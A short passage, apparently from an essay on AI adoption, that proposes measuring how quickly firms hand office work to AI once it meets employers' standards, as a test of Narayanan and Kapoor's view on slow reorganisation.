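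One possible test is how long firms take to hand over a kind of office work once AI can reliably do it to the standard employers expect of staff. If most firms in that field do so within two or three years, slow reorganisation was not the main obstacle. If most still haven't after ten, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been largely right. The test can't begin yet for work as varied as Epoch AI's, because AI can't reliably do it to that standard.
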